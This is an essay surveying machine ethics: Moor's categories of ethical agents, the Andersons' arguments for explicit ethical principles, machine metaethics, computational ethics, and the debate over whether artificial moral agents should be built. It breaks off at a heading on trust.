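# Machine ethics as a field: its goals, its assumptions and whether ethics can be computed

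## What machine ethics is, and what it means to ask questions about the field itself

Machine ethics is the research field that aims to make machines' own behaviour ethically acceptable. It deals with machines that act for some time without a person steering them, such as care robots, self-driving cars and programs that allocate emergency aid. Computer scientists and philosophers work in it. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, the philosopher James Moor (2007) lists "robot ethics" and "computational ethics" as other names for the subject, although many writers reserve "robot ethics" for the conduct of the people who design and use robots.

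Computer ethics is an older field about what people may ethically do with computers. When AAAI, a scientific society for artificial intelligence research, described its first symposium on machine ethics, it listed hacking, software ownership and privacy as typical topics of computer ethics.

The same machine can raise questions of both sorts. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, who organised that first symposium, give an example in the *General Introduction* to their 2011 collection *Machine Ethics*. They describe a demonstration video of a small mobile robot that does little more than set and give reminders. The robot asks a patient whether she has taken her medicine, asks to see the empty pillbox, and then lectures her on how important the medicine is. A relative watches over the internet, and nothing in the video suggests that the patient knows.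 Computer ethics covers whether the relative may watch her, and machine ethics covers whether the robot should lecture a competent adult.

Someone might object that the second question is also about a person, because a programmer wrote the lecture. Susan Leigh Anderson partly agrees in *Asimov’s “Three Laws of Robotics” and Machine Metaethics*, her paper for the 2005 symposium. If designers follow an ethical principle themselves and build limits into the machine accordingly, she counts their work as computer ethics, because humans do the ethical thinking. For her, machine ethics requires the machine itself to have the principle, or a procedure for learning it from dilemmas with correct answers, and to use it to guide its own actions. Her test is whether the machine can judge a dilemma that nobody has given it before.

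This is a strict boundary, and a definition based only on behaviour would include many machines that fail her test. The Andersons have since loosened another boundary. In Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), *Towards Moral Machines*, a published conversation, Michael Anderson says that the two of them see little difference between machine ethics and AI ethics, except that AI ethics concentrates on systems produced by deep learning (training large neural networks on data). This view is hard to reconcile with their earlier contrast, since much of AI ethics concerns what companies and governments do with such systems.

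### How the field began

The phrase "machine ethics" goes back at least to 1987, when Mitchell Waldrop wrote in *AI Magazine* that intelligent machines would embody values whether or not their programmers meant them to. He suggested that people might need a theory and practice of machine ethics. Michael Anderson recalls that most people still took the idea for science fiction at the turn of the century.

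Researchers began to meet in 2002, when a conference in Baden-Baden, Germany, included a workshop on the cognitive, emotional and ethical aspects of decision making in humans and AI. *A Brief History of Machine Ethics and Related Work* names the Andersons and the philosopher Colin Allen among the participants in these workshops, which Iva Smit chaired, in later years with Wendell Wallach. The AAAI symposium followed in Arlington, Virginia, as part of a series that AAAI held from 4 to 6 November 2005. The papers that AAAI (2005) published from it cover most of the topics the field has worked on since: a mobile robot based on utilitarian principles, a Kantian approach, robots controlled by a formal logic of obligation, the legal status of machines, and at least one critique of the whole enterprise.

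In July 2006 the journal *IEEE Intelligent Systems* published a special issue on machine ethics. It included a paper by Moor on the field's nature and difficulty, and *Why Machine Ethics?* by Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), which made a case for the field. Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* (2009) is about how one might build an artificial moral agent, meaning a machine that does moral reasoning without real-time human input. Authors differ on how much more the term requires. The Andersons' 2011 collection gathered much of this work. One of its five parts is made up of essays on problems that their authors thought the field had to resolve before it could progress.

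### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

"Ethical machine" can mean several things, and most writers distinguish them using a scheme of Moor's. He states it most clearly in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, a short magazine article from 2009, which distinguishes the following.

An ethical-impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. A digital watch qualifies if it helps its owner keep appointments. So do the robot jockeys that ride racing camels in Qatar, because they reduce the demand for child jockeys. The impact can also be bad, and it can change over time. Moor imagines a program that compares dates and has the millennium bug, so it does good until the end of 1999 and harm afterwards.

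An implicit ethical agent is a machine that its designers have constrained to avoid unethical behaviour, but that has no representation of ethical principles. Moor's examples are cash machines, which must pay out the right sum and often limit daily withdrawals, and devices that warn pilots when they are approaching the ground or another aircraft. This category also has an unethical counterpart, such as a home computer that a virus has caused to send spam.

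An explicit ethical agent represents ethical principles or categories and uses them to choose and justify its actions. The Andersons explain Moor's idea through chess. A chess program represents the board, generates the legal moves and assesses how much each one helps towards checkmate. Similarly, an explicit ethical agent would represent the situation, generate the possible actions and assess each one by an ethical theory. Moor has to turn to fiction for an example, Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act: do not harm a human being or allow one to come to harm, obey human orders unless that breaks the first law, and protect yourself unless that breaks either of the others.

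A full ethical agent also has the features that people usually ascribe to normal adult humans, such as consciousness, free will and intentionality (roughly, having beliefs and desires that are about something). Moor thinks the field should aim at explicit agents and need not wait for full ones. Whether anything less than a full agent can act ethically at all is a separate dispute.

Examples from medicine can illustrate the four kinds of agent. An alarm clock that happens to remind a patient to take her tablets is an ethical-impact agent. A dispenser that locks after releasing the day's dose, because its maker worried about overdoses, is an implicit ethical agent. A robot that weighs her health against her right to decide for herself would be an explicit ethical agent, and a human nurse is a full ethical agent.

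Moor's list of categories has varied. The version that the Andersons summarise begins with "normative agents", such as a theorem-proving program, which people can judge only by how well it does its job. Moor also allows that one machine can be of several kinds at once, and that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only one of degree. The Andersons report the view that neural networks fall into a grey area between the two, since a network can learn to give acceptable verdicts without anyone writing a principle into it.

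Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018) give a good example of a borderline case in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*. A system watches patients through a camera, infers their blood sugar from the video, and offers insulin when the level reaches a fixed threshold. Its actions matter ethically, and inferring blood sugar from video is hard, but the ethical part of its work is trivial because it only applies one unambiguous rule. Cave and colleagues therefore place ethical problems on a spectrum from trivial to difficult, and measure difficulty relative to the information and resources the machine has.

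They also find that the word "ethical" changes meaning halfway down Moor's list. An implicit ethical agent behaves ethically, and its opposite is an unethical machine, such as a cash machine that steals bank details. An explicit ethical agent reasons about ethics, and its opposite is an amoral machine, such as a car with seat belts. An explicit ethical agent could therefore reason about right and wrong and still behave badly. Moor's labels don't distinguish the two senses, so calling a machine an "ethical agent" is not always praise.

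The steps between the kinds of agent also differ in size. In *How ethical is your ethical robot?*, the roboticist Alan Winfield calls the step from impact to implicit agents relatively small and the step from implicit to explicit agents much bigger. He sees a "huge gulf" between explicit and full agents, and thinks full agents would need something close to human intelligence. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) say in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency* that the pressing question is what kind of ethical decision making machines can do, not whether a machine can be a moral agent or a legal person.

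### Which principle should the robot follow?

Suppose a care robot brings a patient her evening medicine and she refuses it. She is an adult of sound mind. The robot can accept her decision, try again to persuade her, or inform her doctor. Which should it do, and on what principle? This is a first-order question, meaning that its answer is a moral verdict or rule. The Andersons chose a very similar dilemma for their first program, MedEthEx, which advised health-care workers rather than acting by itself.

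Philosophers approach such questions with normative theories, which are general accounts of what makes actions right. Four of these theories come up often in machine ethics.

- According to act utilitarianism, the right action is the one that brings about the greatest net good, with everyone's good counting equally. The robot would estimate what each option does for the well-being of the patient and of everybody else it affects, and take the option with the highest total.
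- Kantian ethics, after Immanuel Kant, requires people to act only on rules that they could will everyone to follow, and to treat persons never merely as means. A robot on these lines would not hide the tablet in her food, however much good it did her.
- Virtue ethics starts from character. The right action is what a person with virtues such as kindness and honesty would do, so the robot's designers would ask how a good nurse behaves when a patient says no. Susan Leigh Anderson holds that to make this approach precise one has to spell the virtues out as actions.
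- W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), held that there are several prima facie duties. A prima facie duty is one that holds unless a stronger duty overrides it in the case at hand. The robot has a duty to protect the patient's health and a duty to respect her autonomy, and must find out which is the stronger tonight.

Ross's theory fits the example most naturally, and Anderson prefers it to theories with a single absolute duty, because counterexamples to those are easy to find. She admits that it has a serious gap, since Ross gave no procedure for deciding between conflicting duties. She thinks a machine might learn one by generalising from ethical experts' intuitions about particular cases. For the care robot, this would mean showing it many refusals, some of a trivial medicine and some of a vital one, with what the experts would have it do in each, so that it could work out when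 health should take priority.

### Questions about the field

Even if everyone on the design team agreed to use Ross's duties, writing the program would not answer some other questions. Is there a correct answer about this patient? If there is, can an algorithm compute it from the information the robot has? What should the robot do when experts disagree about a case? These are questions about the project of machine ethics, and Anderson named the inquiry into them "machine metaethics". She writes that it "talks about the field, rather than doing work in it".

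In her 2005 list of examples, she asks what the field is ultimately for, what it would mean to give a machine an ethical dimension, and whether ethics is computable. She also asks whether one ethical theory is the correct one to build in, whether anyone should expect that theory to be complete, with an answer to every dilemma, and whether the designers must settle the moral status of the machine itself. A later version of the list, in Anderson and Anderson (2011), *Machine Metaethics*, adds the importance of consistency and the question of how central ethics is to developing intelligent machines in general.

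The care robot shows why Anderson includes the item about moral status. Unlike a program that only advises a nurse, a robot that acts on its own principles cannot leave itself out of the calculation, because most ethical theories require an agent to consider everyone who counts, including the agent. If the robot would damage itself by catching the patient as she falls, its designers need to have decided whether that damage matters morally or only as a repair expense.

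Cave and colleagues use "machine metaethics" more widely, for philosophical inquiry into the implications of the technology. They restrict "machine ethics" to research that contributes directly to the creation of ethical machines, including theory that helps the builders. They give their own paper, on the reasons for pursuing machine ethics and the risks of doing so, as an example of machine metaethics.

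The two uses of "machine metaethics" only partly overlap. For Cave and colleagues, whether society would one day have to grant rights to a chatbot that reasons well about morality is clearly a question of machine metaethics, while Anderson considers a machine's status because a principle for its behaviour depends on it. Anderson also suggests, in her discussion of machine metaethics, that a program could learn to settle conflicts between duties. Cave and colleagues' definition would place that suggestion in machine ethics, because it is the sort of theory that helps people to build something. The narrower meaning, inquiry into the goals, assumptions and feasibility of machine ethics, is more useful, because the wider one includes nearly any philosophical worry about ethical machines, even those that have no bearing on whether the project makes sense.

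Both uses differ from metaethics, the long-established branch of philosophy that studies moral judgement in general. It covers whether there are moral facts, what people mean when they call something wrong, and how anyone could know that it is. Some of it does enter machine metaethics. Anderson discusses ethical relativism, the view that when people disagree about whether an action is right, both sides are correct. If the patient's son thinks the robot should insist on the medicine and her daughter thinks it should not, a relativist would say that both are right, and the designers would first have to ask whose verdict to aim at. Anderson rejects relativism, mainly because it would leave nobody able to criticise even the most heinous acts of others.

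Settling every question in metaethics would not be enough to establish whether ethics is computable, because that also depends on facts about algorithms. A programmer could even write a working utilitarian robot while believing utilitarianism is false. Anderson considers this approach of implementing a theory without claiming that it is the right one. She objects that machine ethics would then become an exercise in what can be computed, of little worth except as practice.

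## What the field is trying to achieve

In 2005 Susan Leigh Anderson wrote that the ultimate goal of machine ethics is a machine that follows an ideal ethical principle or set of principles. In the 2021 conversation with her and colleagues, she said that the main purpose is to ensure that autonomous systems behave ethically when they deal with people, and that a secondary purpose is to become clearer about ethics.

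A machine can achieve one of these aims without the other, since it could behave well without following any principle, or behave badly by following a poor one. Writers in the field pursue at least five goals, each with its own standard of success. The care robot that brings a patient her medicine can illustrate them.

- Machines that do no serious wrong. The robot succeeds if it does not injure, deceive, bully or neglect the patient, whatever goes on inside it. People can check this by observing it over many visits.
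- Machines that follow explicit principles. The robot succeeds if it contains a principle about refusals, and if that principle is what actually makes it wait, persuade her or call the doctor.
- Machines that are moral agents. The robot succeeds if it meets the conditions for having moral responsibilities of its own. Philosophers disagree about those conditions, so there is no agreed test.
- Machines that advise people on ethics. A program succeeds if a nurse who consults it makes better decisions than she would have made alone.
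- Better ethical theory. The work succeeds if philosophers end up with a sound principle they did not have before, or find a contradiction they had missed. This could happen even if nobody ever used the robot.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, argue that anyone who aims to prevent harm should talk about safety instead of morality. Lift doors have sensors and lawn mowers have guards, but nobody calls them moral. They also insist that ethics involves much more than safety, which suggests a reply. A robot that lies to a patient about what is in her pill wrongs her even if it never injures her. Doing no serious wrong is therefore a wider goal than safety, although designers can often pursue it by the same ordinary means.

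Cave and colleagues distinguish three standards for how well a machine should behave: the least that people would accept from a human, the behaviour they would like to see from a human, and a level higher than any that humans now meet. Even the lowest standard is demanding, because people often fall short of it. But it may still be too low for machines, since a small mistake that one driver makes occasionally becomes a serious problem when every car from a large manufacturer makes it.

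Most of this work does not require machines to be moral agents. The Andersons think a machine could do the right thing, and justify it, without the consciousness or free will that may be needed for it to be to blame for what it does. Cave and colleagues likewise leave "agent" out of their statement of the field's aims, because the word brings in disputes about rights and responsibilities.

Cave and colleagues connect two of the other goals by treating machines that can reason about ethics as a means of getting machines that behave acceptably. This is useful because people can then test whether ethical reasoning improves behaviour, and whether it does so with fewer resources than the alternatives. Often it will not. For example, a control system may have to manage very complicated processes in an automated factory, but if the only moral concern is that the machines stop when a person walks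 in, its designers can write in that one rule.

### The argument for explicit principles

The Andersons accept that designers can prevent some bad behaviour by building in constraints, but they argue that this is not enough and that the field should aim to build explicit ethical agents. Their argument can be set out in four premises.

1. Machines will act in ways that affect people, and people need to be confident that these acts are ethically acceptable.
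2. To earn that confidence a machine must be able to justify its acts, which it can do only by citing an acceptable principle that it is following.
3. Machines will meet situations that nobody anticipated. A principle gives a machine a way to work out what to do in them, and a set of ready-made responses to particular situations does not.
4. An ethical agent must be able to revise its ethical beliefs, and principles play an essential part in revising them.

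They conclude that machines need an explicit representation of ethical principles. They compare the difference between having such principles and only behaving as they require to Kant's distinction between acting from a sense of duty and merely acting in accordance with it. A dispenser that locks itself after the day's dose acts in accordance with duty, but it has no principle to cite if the patient asks why.

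The premise about confidence is the least controversial, although how much explanation people need varies. Cave and colleagues compare two medical systems. One recommends patients for a particular cancer treatment, and doctors can judge it by whether fewer people die or fall ill from untreated tumours or needless treatment. Good results might justify trusting it even without an explanation. The other manages all of a hospital's treatment decisions, including which groups of patients get priority. No simple count of outcomes would show whether it had chosen well, so people would have to look at its reasons.

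### Could a machine give reasons without stored principles?

In one sense, a program clearly could give reasons without stating a general principle. The computer scientist Bruce McLaren wrote a program called Truth-Teller that compares two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. It lists the reasons that apply to both cases, those that apply more strongly in one, and those that apply in only one. Similarly, a nurse might explain that she accepted Tuesday's refusal because it resembled Monday's in every respect that mattered, without stating a general principle. Truth-Teller is only a partial counterexample, because it does not reach a verdict of its own.

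Systems that learn from data are a harder test. A large language model, which learns to produce text from a great deal of human writing, can give a fluent moral justification on request, even if nobody has written a principle into it. But that justification may have nothing to do with what the system did. Cave and colleagues say that explanations must at least partly reflect the actual reasoning behind a decision to be more than "just-so" stories. If the robot calls the doctor because the patient raised her voice, then cites a duty to prevent harm, its explanation is worthless, even if it sounds sensible.

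This requirement is different from the Andersons'. A machine could store one principle and act on something else, so a stored principle doesn't guarantee an honest explanation. An honest explanation may not need a stored principle either, since a machine that decides by comparing cases could truthfully report the comparison. People need the explanation to match the cause of the act. Making the machine decide by a principle written into it is probably the simplest way to achieve this, but the word "only" in the premise is too strong.

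Michael Anderson would probably not be satisfied with this. In the conversation with Anderson and colleagues, he doubts that anyone could ever guarantee ethical behaviour from systems that learn as black boxes from unvetted data, and he thinks such systems are unlikely to be acceptable without a guarantee. People have adopted many of them without one. That does not refute him if he meant that people should not accept them, because the public can accept a technology that is not acceptable, as van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out using the example of location tracking on phones.

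### Do principles settle new cases?

Suppose the robot has the principle that it should respect a patient's refusal if she makes it freely and understands the consequences. One evening, after two nights without sleep, the patient refuses her tablet and says a neighbour told her it was dangerous. Nobody anticipated this case. The principle identifies what matters, which a list of old cases would not do, but it does not settle whether a tired and misinformed patient is refusing freely. A person or another part of the machine has to judge that before the robot can apply the principle.

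Cave and colleagues treat identifying the relevant aspects of a situation as a problem in its own right, and write that there is usually no general and fully specific principle for doing so. They use "moral complexity" for conditions in which ethicists cannot state a fully specific principle for action and the possible situations are too varied to list in advance. This is a difficulty for the argument for explicit principles, because machines most need ethical reasoning in the conditions where nobody can give them a specific enough principle. The Andersons' solution is for the machine to learn a more specific principle from examples.

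In the 2021 conversation, the interviewers raise a similar difficulty, asking the Andersons whether a finite set of principles could enable a machine to recognise every situation that calls for ethical thought. Susan Leigh Anderson replies that machines will work in particular domains with a limited number of relevant features. She adds that a machine never has to decide whether a situation is ethically significant, because its principle should cover every action, however trivial. Her reply addresses when to apply the principle, but leaves open how the robot would detect a relevant feature that its designers had left off the list, such as the neighbour's bad advice.

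Systems without explicit principles can also handle new cases to some extent. The Andersons themselves describe a small neural network that the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained on cases of killing and letting die. It gave plausible verdicts on a variety of cases outside its training set. The main advantage of an explicit principle may therefore be that people can see in advance what the verdict on a new case will be, and dispute it.

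The premise about revising beliefs also comes from Guarini. He concluded from his work that the network could not fully account for moral reasoning. He argues that a designer who builds a machine that cannot question its first instructions is assuming those instructions were perfect. He thinks principles help with revision, for instance in finding the morally relevant difference between two similar cases.

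Engineers can retrain a network when its verdicts turn out to be wrong, but Guarini is interested in a machine that could notice the mistake itself. His evidence is modest, since he claims only that some human reflection seems to require explicit rules. To revise its principles, a machine would also need a procedure for deciding when they had failed. Without one, a robot with a fixed rule about refusals could apply it for ever. The more freely the robot could use such a procedure, the harder it would be for people to predict its behaviour, and predictability was one of the attractions of explicit principles.

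Together, the premises make a good case for giving a machine explicit principles when people cannot judge it by its results, but they do not show that every machine that does ethically important work needs such principles.

### Starting with an adviser

Anderson proposed in 2005 that the field should first build programs that advise people on ethical dilemmas, and only later build machines that act on ethical principles. She gives four practical reasons. Designers could limit an adviser to a small group of users and a few kinds of situation. The public would probably accept it more easily, because people would still make the decisions. Users could supply the information the program needed, and getting such information is a big problem for AI in general. The program could also pass the hardest dilemmas back to the user, which matters because even experts disagree about some of them. A machine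 that had to act in such a case would either be stuck or decide arbitrarily, and she finds both unsatisfactory.

Her main reason is that designers have to settle the moral status of a robot that acts on its own principles, but not that of an adviser.

The proposal is a sensible way to begin, but it postpones several problems. The adviser will still give bad advice if its principle about refusals of medicine is wrong, and Anderson admits that the lack of an agreed and complete ethical theory is a concern for the whole project. The proposal also avoids the question of the adviser's own moral standing, but not the question of who else counts. Anderson assumes either that the dilemmas will involve only humans or that only humans count, and neither assumption would work for an adviser to a vet.

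Success with an adviser may not carry over to a robot either. If the nurse tells the program that the patient is confused and the likely harm is serious, she has already done much of the difficult work. A robot alone with the patient would have to do that work itself, and it would have nobody to hand a close decision to. Michael Anderson later suggested that when duties are very closely balanced, the machine should simply choose either action when time is up. He recalls his wife hearing from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that "ethics is what you do when you run out of time." This approach is reasonable for exact ties, but less so for the cases that worried her in 2005, where experts disagree and each side may think the other's choice seriously wrong.

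The main reason for starting with an adviser has also weakened, on the Andersons' own account. In 2021 Susan Leigh Anderson says that a machine doesn't need to determine its own status to decide how to treat others. Michael Anderson explains that a robot's duty to maintain itself need not imply that it has moral standing, because the robot must stay in working order to help its user. A robot about to catch a falling patient would then count damage to itself only as a loss of future help. Designers can build a robot this way without settling its status. But if the robot did have standing, the calculation would leave out something that matters, which was the worry in 2005.

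### Does programming ethics improve ethics?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett said in a 2006 talk that "AI makes Philosophy honest". Anderson and Anderson, in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (2009), quote him to support their view that trying to program ethics can improve ethical theory. A programmer has to specify steps that a philosopher could leave vague for the reader to fill in.

*Computational ethics* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) introduces its programme with the example of allocating donated kidneys. It seems reasonable to start with the rule that as many patients as possible should receive a kidney. Suppose there are two kidneys and three patients. The first kidney is compatible with Ana and Ben, and the second only with Carl. The hospital can perform two transplants whether it gives the first kidney to Ana or to Ben, so the rule gives no reason to prefer either of them. Anyone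 who programs the rule must add another criterion, such as urgency, age, waiting time or chance, and defend it.

Programming reveals the gap but doesn't show how to fill it. The Andersons make a stronger claim, that machines can discover new principles. Their evidence is a rule about when a doctor should challenge a patient's refusal. Their program derived it from the right answers to 4 of 18 types of case, and it also fitted the other 14. They believe that nobody had stated this rule before, although it was implicit in what medical ethicists already agreed on. Stating it is a limited advance, because a rule derived from expert verdicts and checked against more of them cannot show that the experts are mistaken. The Andersons add that if ethicists continue to disagree, a precise framework will at least show what they disagree about. Two doctors who argue over a refusal might find that they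 rank harm and freedom the same way and differ only about how free the patient was.

In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Caspar Oesterheld gives two further reasons why the perspective of machine ethics might help. The first is that the need for formality forces people to discard intuitions that prevent a coherent theory. The second is that people may reject a demanding theory because they would have to live by it, and they lose that motive when a machine will follow the theory instead. For example, if a theory required its followers to give away most of their income, a person might look for faults in it that he would not look for in a theory meant for robots.

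Oesterheld favours preference utilitarianism, the theory that one should satisfy the preferences of all concerned as far as possible. He rejects theories that distinguish between the direct and indirect consequences of an act, or between doing harm and allowing it, partly because he thinks nobody can define these distinctions precisely for every kind of machine. The risk in this method is that an idea may be hard to formalise only because the available formal tools are poor, and not because it is confused. If difficulty alone were a reason to reject a theory, it would apply to his own, since he acknowledges that someone still has to define the preferences of any given object.

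Distance also biases the choice of ethical theory. Oesterheld argues that people should see themselves as the potential victims of a powerful machine, and that victims care about what happens to them, not about the machine's intentions. This viewpoint may remove excuses, but it favours theories that judge acts by their results. The Andersons valued precision just as much and arrived at Ross's theory of several duties, so formal discipline evidently does not lead everyone to the same theory.

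### The objection from moral psychology

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reject the idea that building moral machines will give people a better understanding of human morality. They say that ethical theories have little to do with how people actually reason. They cite psychological research which suggests that emotions, humanity's evolutionary past and irrelevant features of a situation influence moral judgement, though they note intense debate about these studies. A machine that follows Kant's or Ross's theory would then reveal little about human morality.

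This is a good objection to anyone who expects a theory-driven robot to explain human psychology, but it does not affect the claim that programming improves the theories. A programmer can discover that a theory of what people ought to do is inconsistent or incomplete, whether or not anyone reasons by that theory. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins quote the computer scientist James Gips as one of their targets, but he hoped to learn about the assumptions built into ethical theories. He also hoped that people would learn to behave more ethically. Psychology does matter for that hope, since people who do not reason by theories may not change their behaviour when a theory improves.

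Researchers can, however, find the gap in the kidney rule with a program and some imaginary patients, without letting a machine decide about real ones. The benefit to theory is therefore a reason for research, but a weak reason for selling robots that reason about ethics. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could accept this, because their proposed moratorium covers only commercial products and would leave academics free to study the subject.

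### Computational ethics

Awad and colleagues, who include both Andersons, respond to the gap between theory and psychology by making the study of human moral judgement part of the project. They define computational ethics as the attempt to state both ethical theories and human moral thinking as algorithms. Its two goals are to help engineers build ethical AI systems and to describe human moral judgement in computational terms. The second adds to the five goals above. Researchers would achieve it if their model accurately predicted people's judgements in new cases, even if those judgements were wrong.

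The model for this programme is the work of David Marr, who explained vision as a process that turns one kind of information into another. His approach helped engineers build machines that see and helped scientists understand human sight. Awad and colleagues hope for a similar exchange in ethics. One of the early results they cite concerns "universalization", a way in which people judge an act that no existing rule covers. They estimate how many people would want to do the act and be in a position to, estimate what would happen if they all did it, and convert the result into a judgement of how acceptable the act is. On this account, people will judge it wrong to pick a flower in a public garden if two thousand visitors want to, because the garden would be left bare, whereas little would be lost if only two wanted to.

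The framework connects the two goals using a version of reflective equilibrium, a method associated with John Rawls. The method is to compare general principles with judgements about particular cases, and change one or the other until they agree. In the computational version, the principles are formal models or code, and the judgements are data from representative samples of experts and the public. Researchers formalise a principle, evaluate its results, and repeat.

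Awad and colleagues illustrate the steps with kidney allocation. Suppose an algorithm gives priority to patients in better general health. Evaluating its decisions may reveal that it disadvantages poorer patients, who tend to have more additional illnesses. The researchers would then change the algorithm, state the consideration they had overlooked, and test the new version.

Experts and the public sometimes disagree about what machines should do. In 2016 Germany set up a commission on the ethics of self-driving cars, which ruled out using the ages of potential victims to decide whom to save. Surveys found that the public was typically willing to spare the young over the old. Awad and colleagues leave open which view a car should follow. They discuss several options, such as informing the public better, or programming machines with what people would believe if they were free of ignorance,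 confusion and bias. The last option requires somebody to decide what counts as a bias. Whether the commission was right depends on whether the preference for saving the young is a bias or a sound moral judgement, and data about what people prefer cannot settle that.

The comparison with vision is weakest when it comes to checking answers. When a program classifies a mole as malignant, a laboratory can examine the tissue to check the result. In ethics, researchers can check a judgement only against principles and other judgements. An accurate model of human moral judgement would also reproduce the faults in that judgement, which Susan Leigh Anderson had warned against a year before the paper appeared. "We are not ideal beings!" she said of attempts to copy human intelligence and values, and she thought machines could do better.

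## Whether artificial moral agents should be built

Even if engineers learned to build machines that reason about ethics, people would still have to decide whether to use them. In 2018, Van Wynsberghe and Robbins examined the reasons machine ethicists had offered for building artificial moral agents, rejected each of them, and concluded that machine ethicists had to find better ones.

They define an artificial moral agent as a robot that does moral reasoning without real-time human input, and they require this reasoning to aim beyond decisions about safety and security. A lift door that reopens for a passenger therefore does not count.

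*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) replies to each reason in turn. Its eight authors, who include both Andersons and Winfield, write separately and often disagree, but all think the research is worthwhile. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan argue that engineers should develop artificial moral agents for some purposes and not for others. They use the term for both software and robots that are at least explicit ethical agents in Moor's sense. Most of their argument concerns simple agents that handle moral problems in a single domain, such as driving.

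### Are they inevitable?

Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach called artificial moral agents "necessary and, in a weak sense, inevitable". They argued that robots are moving into hospitals, homes and armies, where they will face moral problems and need to reason about them.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins accept that robots will enter such places, but they distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role in it. A therapy dog in a care home could hurt someone, so its trainers make sure it is reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Similarly, Corti, an AI system, listens to emergency calls and estimates from the caller's breathing and speech whether the caller is having a heart attack. It passes the estimate to a human operator, who decides what to do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also argue that if every device that could harm someone needed moral reasoning,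 even a kettle would need it.

The philosopher Fabio Fossa, in Poulsen and colleagues, replies that Corti is a poor test because it is not autonomous. If a task requires moral agency when a person does it, anyone who automates the whole task also hands the moral part to the machine. Driving is such a task. Society can forbid self-driving cars, build them with no moral sensitivity, or try to build some in, and Fossa thinks the last option is best. Winfield agrees with the critics that explicit ethical agents are not inevitable.

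Formosa and Ryan concede that inevitability would not be a reason in favour of anything, and they agree that a toaster needs no moral reasoning. But there is no time to consult a person when a car is in an emergency, so they think some machines will have to make moral decisions by themselves.

Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, answer that this situation arises only because people chose to put such cars on the road. Laws could restrict the cars or require a human to stay in control. Sison and Redín point out that the existence of landmines does not oblige any government to use them or invent better ones.

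This reply defeats the claim that artificial moral agents are inevitable. But Fossa's argument still supports the weaker claim that if people automate a whole task that includes moral choices, the machine's behaviour will settle those choices, even if its designers never thought about them.

### Is safety engineering enough?

The roboticist Matthias Scheutz claimed that building morally competent robots is the only way to minimise harm to humans. In reply, van Wynsberghe and Robbins point to ordinary safety features and limits on where a machine is used as alternatives. For example, people keep chainsaws out of nurseries rather than trying to build ethics into them. They add that calling a robot "moral" may increase sales but deceives the public by inviting users to believe that the robot cares about them.

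Fossa replies by imagining a patient whose illness has left her very weak but has not affected her judgement. A robot feeds her without ever hurting her. One day she decides to stop eating, but the robot keeps feeding her. This is as safe as before, but many people would think the robot was doing something wrong. The Andersons give the opposite example, in which a robot minding a young child rightly pushes him over to stop him running in front of a car.

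Formosa and Ryan describe three kinds of case in which they think safety is not enough:

- Harm will happen if the machine does nothing. A safe robot will not knock anyone into a river, but it will not try to rescue a person who falls in.
- The machine must weigh one person's safety against another's, as when a robotic triage nurse has too little medicine for everyone.
- Safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses her tablets.

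They add that a machine needs moral reasoning in these cases only if handing the decision to a human is impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate. Sison and Redín reply that designers could build a separate rescue robot for the river, and that the other two cases arise only if humans allow them.

Much of this disagreement depends on what "safety" includes. In a narrow sense, a robot is safe if it does not physically injure anyone. The feeding robot is safe in this sense, even if it wrongs its patient. In a wider sense, a robot is safe only if it does not wrong anyone. Such robots might well be all a hospital needs, but engineers could not build them without deciding when to respect a patient's refusal and whose injury matters more. The claim that safety engineering can replace ethics is therefore plausible only if safety engineering already includes some ethical judgement.

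However, agreeing on a definition would not end the dispute, because the engineers could make that judgement themselves. The philosopher Alejandro Rosas, who also co-wrote the joint response, describes how a care robot could follow rules of the form "if the facts are p, do x". Its programmers would derive the rules from ethical principles, but the robot would not contain the principles or reason from them. For example, a hospital could make the moral choice in advance by programming its triage robot to treat the most urgent patient first and, if two are equally urgent, the one who arrived first.

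Formosa and Ryan's argument has a problem, because their cases show that someone has to make a moral choice but not that the machine has to. Their example of an explicit ethical agent is a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number, on the grounds that this will maximise happiness and that maximising happiness is right. A car with only the counting rule would swerve in the same way, but it would be an implicit ethical agent.

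The case for building moral reasoning into machines is therefore stronger where people cannot write adequate rules in advance. Rosas thinks rules are enough in narrow domains, and he recommends them even for crash dilemmas, where he wants the law to constrain the programming. He expects robots to need moral reasoning once they can learn about any subject and move around freely. Adam Poulsen, the lead author of the joint response, would combine rules with moral reasoning. His example is an autonomous wheelchair that lets an impatient user take over the steering because independence matters to her, but locks the controls if she is about to hit someone.

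### Unpredictable machines and restricted places

Some machine ethicists argue that robots are becoming too complex for engineers to foresee what they will do, so the robots need moral competence to govern their own behaviour. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict where people use robots. The designers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, could not predict its next move, but this did no harm because it could only play Go.

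Formosa and Ryan reply that this approach has serious drawbacks for machines such as cars. They discuss Robbins's later idea of "envelopment", which means enclosing a machine in surroundings that suit it, as in a dishwasher. Enveloped cars would need special zones without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Everywhere else, people would still depend on human drivers, whom Formosa and Ryan consider more dangerous. Even inside a zone, a car could break down in front of another, or an animal could get in.

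AI agents based on large language models have made this dispute more pressing. Companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and part of their appeal is that one agent can do many kinds of work. Such an agent is harder to confine to a single setting than a program that plays Go, although its owner can still limit which files and accounts it can use.

Lack of time, which Formosa and Ryan rely on in the case of cars, matters less here. An agent about to send a misleading email for a business could usually wait for a person to read it. If the business doesn't want to wait, the reason is cost or convenience. That may sometimes be a good enough reason, but it is much weaker than having no time to consult anyone before a crash.

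### Would people trust them?

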